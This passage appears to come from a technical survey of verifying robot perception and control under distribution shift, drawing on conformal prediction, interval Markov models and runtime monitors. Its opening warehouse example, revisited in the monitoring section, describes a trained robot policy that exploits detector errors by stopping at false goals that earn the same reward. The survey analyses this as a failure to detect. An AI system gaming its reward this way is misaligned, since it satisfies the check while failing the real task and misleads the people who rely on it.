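Suppose a delivery robot can stop at 1,000 places in a warehouse, one of which is the delivery point. Its detector recognizes the delivery point but also reports *goal* at ten other places, perhaps because they have similar floor markings. It is wrong on 1 per cent of calibration images from all 1,000 places.

Engineers now train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding it whenever the robot reaches a place where the detector reports *goal*. Each step carries a small penalty, so under the best policy the robot drives to the nearest such place. If each of the 11 places is equally likely to be the nearest, the robot stops at a false goal in 10 runs out of 11. The estimates satisfy F *goal* in every run, but the true states satisfy it in only one run in 11.

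The detector and the warehouse are the same as during calibration. A policy that stopped at random places would encounter a detector error in 1 per cent of runs, but the trained policy encounters one in 91 per cent because its reward depends on the detector's output. More training doesn't help, since the reward is the same at a false goal as at the real one.

This effect can occur without learning. Suppose a planner checks 100 corridors, all of them blocked, and takes any that the detector reports as clear. If the detector has a miss rate of 1 per cent and its misses are independent, the planner will take a blocked corridor in 63 per cent of cases.

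In *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), Dixit, Mei and colleagues call the general problem closed-loop distribution shift and point out that calibration can also cause it. If engineers enlarge a detector's bounding boxes after calibration, the robot takes wider detours and sees obstacles from new positions, where the old calibration may not apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the term "endogenous" for a shift caused by a change to the system's own controller.

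### Checking a verified model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues ask how likely an existing proof is to still apply when the environment changes. They first build an interval Markov decision process, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do. They divide the states into tiles, sort the estimates from each tile into bins, and compute an interval for the probability of each bin. The intervals should contain all the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α.

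A model checker then computes the lowest probability, 1 − β, that a run satisfies the specification φ. This φ must be co-safe, meaning that a finite run is enough to confirm it. "Reach the waypoint within 100 steps without a collision" is an example. The result is a guarantee with one probability inside another:

Pr[ Pr(a run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability is over runs, and the outer one is over training datasets. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the real system is among those the model checker analyzed, so it satisfies φ at least as often as the worst of them. The bound can therefore be wrong only if at least one interval misses its true probability, which happens with probability at most α.

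For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new labelled runs. They start from a uniform Bayesian prior over the bin probabilities in each tile and update it with the new counts. Suppose a tile has 11 bins and the new data contain 28 estimates there, with counts of 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 in the first five bins and none in the rest. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, whose parameters are the counts plus one: 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8 for the first five bins, and 1 for each of the other six. They draw many samples from the posterior, and the share that falls inside the old intervals is the tile's conformance confidence.

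If the whole new system lies within the old model with posterior probability 1 − γ, then with confidence 1 − γ it satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − β. This confidence is a degree of belief that depends on the prior, whereas 1 − α describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated datasets. Although α no longer appears in the guarantee, it still affects it, because a smaller α widens the intervals. Wider intervals make the new environment more likely to fit within the old model but lower the guaranteed probability of success.

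In the first case study, a simulated agent has to come within 2 units of a waypoint, which it locates with a noisy sensor, and must not hit either of two barriers. The data were 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the starting point. Peper and colleagues then added a constant bias to the sensor and collected 1,000 runs in each environment:

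| Bias of the sensor | Environments | Runs that succeeded | Median conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 to 3.00 units | 10 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.00 |

The separation is perfect, but the test is easy because every bias is larger than the 2-unit target. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases, for which they could not establish whether the success rate was outside the verified range of 0.58 to 1.

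Tile size also mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison, shrinking the tiles from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998, while the conformance confidence fell from 0.46 to 0.41. (The main results also used tiles of 0.5 units and the same α, so some other setting must have differed.)

In the second case study, Mountain Car, a network estimates the car's position from images with added noise. The model used 100 images in each of 1,008 tiles. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both the car starts near the top of the hill, at or close to full speed. From one of them, it could reach the goal in four steps. The validation data came from 50 further runs with the same level of noise, so this study did not test whether the method detects a shift in real images.

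The guarantee also has two gaps in practice. First, the algorithm divides α among the bins of a tile but not among the tiles, so with 576 tiles and α = 0.05, up to 29 tiles on average could have a wrong interval. The actual number is probably lower because the intervals are conservative. Second, the theorem about new environments requires every tile to conform at once, but the experiments report the median over tiles. If the tiles were independent and each conformed with probability 0.99, the probability that all 576 conformed would be only 0.003. The median is therefore a useful indicator of shift, but it is not the theorem's γ.

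Both steps need the true state for every estimate, so a vehicle cannot perform this check while driving. Each original model required over 100,000 labelled estimates, and the check then requires labelled runs from the new environment. With that much new data, one could also build a new model, although reusing the old one avoids repeating the verification. A new controller is easier to accommodate because the intervals describe perception errors tile by tile, so one can rebuild the transitions and rerun the model checker without new images.

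### The price of a bounded shift

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of conformal prediction for new data whose distribution differs from that of the calibration data by a limited amount. It expresses that limit as an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. The simplest member is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

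Suppose this distance is at most δ. An error bound that covers a share p of calibration errors then covers at least p − δ of the new ones. To have 1 − γ coverage after the shift, one therefore uses the (1 − γ + δ) quantile of the calibration errors, a rule that *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) applies to shifts caused by the controller. For 95 per cent coverage, and with exponentially distributed errors averaging 0.1 metres as an example, the price is as follows:

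| Largest shift δ | Quantile needed | Fewest calibration runs | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 | 0.30 m |
| 0.03 | 98% | 49 | 0.39 m |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 | 0.46 m |
| 0.05 | 100% | no number is enough | none |

A shift as large as the permitted failure rate makes the bound infinite, and such a shift need not be extreme. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example with an estimated shift of 0.129, which rules out any coverage above 87.1 per cent. In the warehouse, false goals make up 1 per cent of the calibration places and 91 per cent of the places where the trained policy stops, so the shift is at least 0.90.

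One can instead bound how much more likely any single outcome becomes in deployment. If no outcome becomes more than twice as likely, the failure rate can at most double, so a 95 per cent guarantee needs the 97.5 per cent quantile. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes that such pointwise bounds can be conservative because they must allow for the largest change anywhere.

The harder problem is finding δ. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a method for predicting during a run whether the system will satisfy its specification. Their guarantee covers any real system within a given distance of the simulator. They acknowledge that this distance is often not known exactly and treat it as a setting that adds robustness. If an engineer guesses the distance, the guarantee is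 conditional on the shift being no larger than the guess.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, agree that nobody can know the shift without prior knowledge, but they try to make it smaller. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment has changed. A generative model trained on several environments produces synthetic errors for the current value of that quantity. The robust margin then has to cover only the difference between synthetic and real errors, which they estimate from test data. For a value with no data, they pool data from the nearest known values.

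The tests concern errors in predicting how other road users move, not errors in perception. They varied the destinations of two simulated vehicles across ten environments, five of which were used to train the generative model. When the calibration data were fixed and the controlled vehicle planned only once, at the start, it often violated its safety constraint. Using synthetic data without a margin did not prevent all violations. With the margin, the method reached its target of 90 per cent coverage in all ten environments and was almost always safe. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions when coverage was poor, so a safe test run is weak evidence that the error bound held.

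### Calibrating over every state

Dixit and colleagues make the calibration independent of the policy, so they do not need to estimate the shift in visited states. Their four-legged robot has to cross a room without touching the chairs, using a pretrained network called 3DETR that draws boxes around the chairs. They treat a whole room as one observation and score it by the smallest margin by which the boxes must grow to cover all the chairs from every position in the room. The conformal bound computed from the scores of about 400 rooms is then large enough for a new room with the chosen probability, wherever the robot goes.

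The argument requires the rooms to be exchangeable but assumes nothing about the distribution of positions, so an engineer can replace the planner without recalibrating. However, the margin is much larger. For 85 per cent coverage, it was 0.73 metres, compared with 0.02 metres when Dixit and colleagues averaged errors over positions in the usual way.

A margin of 0.73 metres around every chair could easily block an 8-by-8-metre room. The robot avoids this by combining views, which works only if the obstacles stand still. If the enlarged boxes from every position contain all the chairs, their intersection does too, so the robot can treat space as free once any view has shown it to be free.

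In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions, although it reached its goal slightly less often than with the other methods. Dixit and colleagues then tested it in 30 real arrangements of chairs, and it was safe in 90 per cent of the trials. With the averaged margin, it collided in half of the trials and mistook occupied space for free space in all of them. With 30 trials, the true rate of safe runs could be from 73 to 98 per cent, a range that includes the 85 per cent target. The margin came from simulated rooms, so the guarantee covers real rooms only if they are like the simulated ones.

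Nobody can check every position, so Dixit and colleagues use a fixed set of sampled positions that a planner can also use for its routes. The calibration is complete for a planner restricted to those positions, but a learned policy that moves freely could end up between them, at an unchecked position where the network fails.

The method also works only if a margin can absorb the error. For the false goals in the warehouse, each building's score would indicate whether the detector is wrong anywhere inside it, and with ten false goals the detector is always wrong somewhere. Calibrating over all states would therefore reveal the problem before deployment but couldn't provide a useful bound. The detector would have to be improved, or the robot would need a second source of evidence, such as a scannable code at the delivery point.

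### Recalibrating as the policy changes

Another approach is to update the policy in small steps and collect new data after each. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the conformal threshold for one policy so that the threshold also covers the next policy.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, calculate such an offset for a car among pedestrians who react to it. The car plans around a predicted path for each pedestrian, widened by a radius r. After running the current policy many times, they compute the conformal bound q on the pedestrians' deviations. If a change in the car's commands can alter those deviations by at most β times the size of the change, a safe radius for the next policy is

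r' = q + β · (size of the change in commands)

This is circular, because the new commands depend on r'. Let κ be β times the largest change in commands per unit of change in the radius. If κ is below 1 and q is no larger than r, the smallest radius that is certain to be safe is

r' = (q + κ · r) / (1 + κ)

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the radius r started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after five updates it was about 1 metre.

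In the pedestrian simulation, the radius settled near 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the 90 per cent target. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the offset, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. The quadcopters were safe with every method, because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour.

Each update has its own guarantee, which holds with 95 per cent confidence over the draw of calibration data. The chances of failure add up under the union bound, so after 20 updates it no longer gives any guarantee for the whole series. A long series therefore needs higher confidence for each update. The proof that the radius converges also requires κ to be below one third, a condition the quadcopter test did not meet. The first policy must already be safe, which usually means starting with a very cautious one.

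For perception errors, the main obstacle is the smoothness assumption behind β. Pedestrians may respond gradually to a car's speed, but a detector's output can flip when the camera moves by a centimetre. In the warehouse, the error jumps from zero to one as the robot enters a false goal, so no finite β describes it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does not need the smoothness assumption. It also starts from a safe policy, and it gives more weight to calibration data that the new policy is more likely to encounter. These weights are ratios of probability densities, which are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces such as images.

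Some schemes have weaker guarantees. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one earlier method is guaranteed to converge to a stable distribution under certain conditions but does not guarantee coverage after each update, and another controls only the long-run average of misses. With a long-run average of 5 per cent, a vehicle can still miss repeatedly just after each update, when its policy is least familiar.

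### Alarms at the edge of the operational design domain

A monitor can check during operation whether the system is still in its operational design domain. Some conditions are directly measurable, such as the sideways speed of other vehicles in Rahaman and colleagues' tests. For others, such as glare, a monitor needs an indirect sign. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives the policy a conformal quantile that grows as predictions become less certain, so the policy can act differently.

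Updating such a quantile requires comparing predictions with actual values. This is easy for a forecast of the next measurement, which arrives a moment later. For a position estimate, the monitor never receives the true position, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as disagreement between sensors.

An alarm does not restore the original guarantee, because the error bound remains unproven in the new conditions. It can at best hand over to a different guarantee, for a fallback that does not depend on the failed perception module. Let β be the risk of a violation inside the domain, d the chance of leaving it, m the chance that the monitor then misses the departure or reacts too late, and f the chance that the fallback fails. The total risk is at most

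β + d · (m + f)

With β = 0.01, d = 0.05, m = 0.2 and f = 0.02, the bound is 0.021. Without a monitor, m is 1 and the bound rises to 0.06. The weak point is m, because engineers can measure it by testing the monitor in known conditions such as fog and glare, but not in conditions nobody has thought of, which is where the monitor is most needed.

These monitors also don't detect a policy that exploits the detector's errors. Every image at a false goal looks like an image from the calibration set, where the 1 per cent error rate was measured. Only the frequency of *goal* reports is unusual, and that would also rise if the robot had learned its task. Checking the robot's true position at the end of some runs would quickly reveal the problem, because 91 per cent of the checks would fail.

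### Propositions that nobody can measure

Everything so far requires pairs of a true value and an estimate. A survey-grade positioning system can supply the true value for "the car is in its lane", but no instrument can supply it for "the driver is yielding", because that proposition concerns an intention, or what the driver would do if the autonomous car pulled out. If the autonomous car waits, what the driver would have done is never observed.

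Without a true value for a proposition, a contract's set M(x) is undefined, a confusion matrix has no rows, and conformal prediction has no error to bound. Human labels help only partly. If three people watch a video and two say that the driver is yielding, calibration against the majority label bounds the detector's disagreement with that label, which may itself be wrong.

Waiting for the outcome doesn't fill the gap either. Suppose a car meets 100 drivers and the detector reports 40 as yielding. The car pulls out in front of these 40, and two fail to slow down, so 5 per cent of the reports it acted on were false. But the probabilistic models need the probability of a report given whether the driver was in fact yielding, and there is no record of whether the other 60 would have yielded, because the car didn't pull out in front of them. The 5 per cent also depends on how the car currently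 drives. More drivers may brake if it starts to pull out more assertively, and fewer may yield if it becomes known for always waiting.

The best available reply is to replace the proposition with a measurable consequence. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues in effect do this by treating a pedestrian's intentions as unobserved noise and bounding only the pedestrian's path. For the driver, the replacement could be "the other car will be slower than 2 metres per second when it reaches the junction". A recording can later show whether this was true, conformal prediction can bound the forecast error, and the offset for policy changes accounts for the driver's reaction if that reaction is gradual enough.

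This is probably enough to avoid collisions, which depend on where the vehicles go and not on what the drivers intend, but it does not verify the original specification. A traffic rule that lets the car go only if the other driver is yielding still contains the unmeasured proposition, and someone has to decide, outside the proof, that the measurable version is an acceptable substitute. Semantic labels are difficult even where a true answer exists. Dixit and colleagues leave the uncertainty in labels such as "pedestrian" and "bicyclist" to future work.
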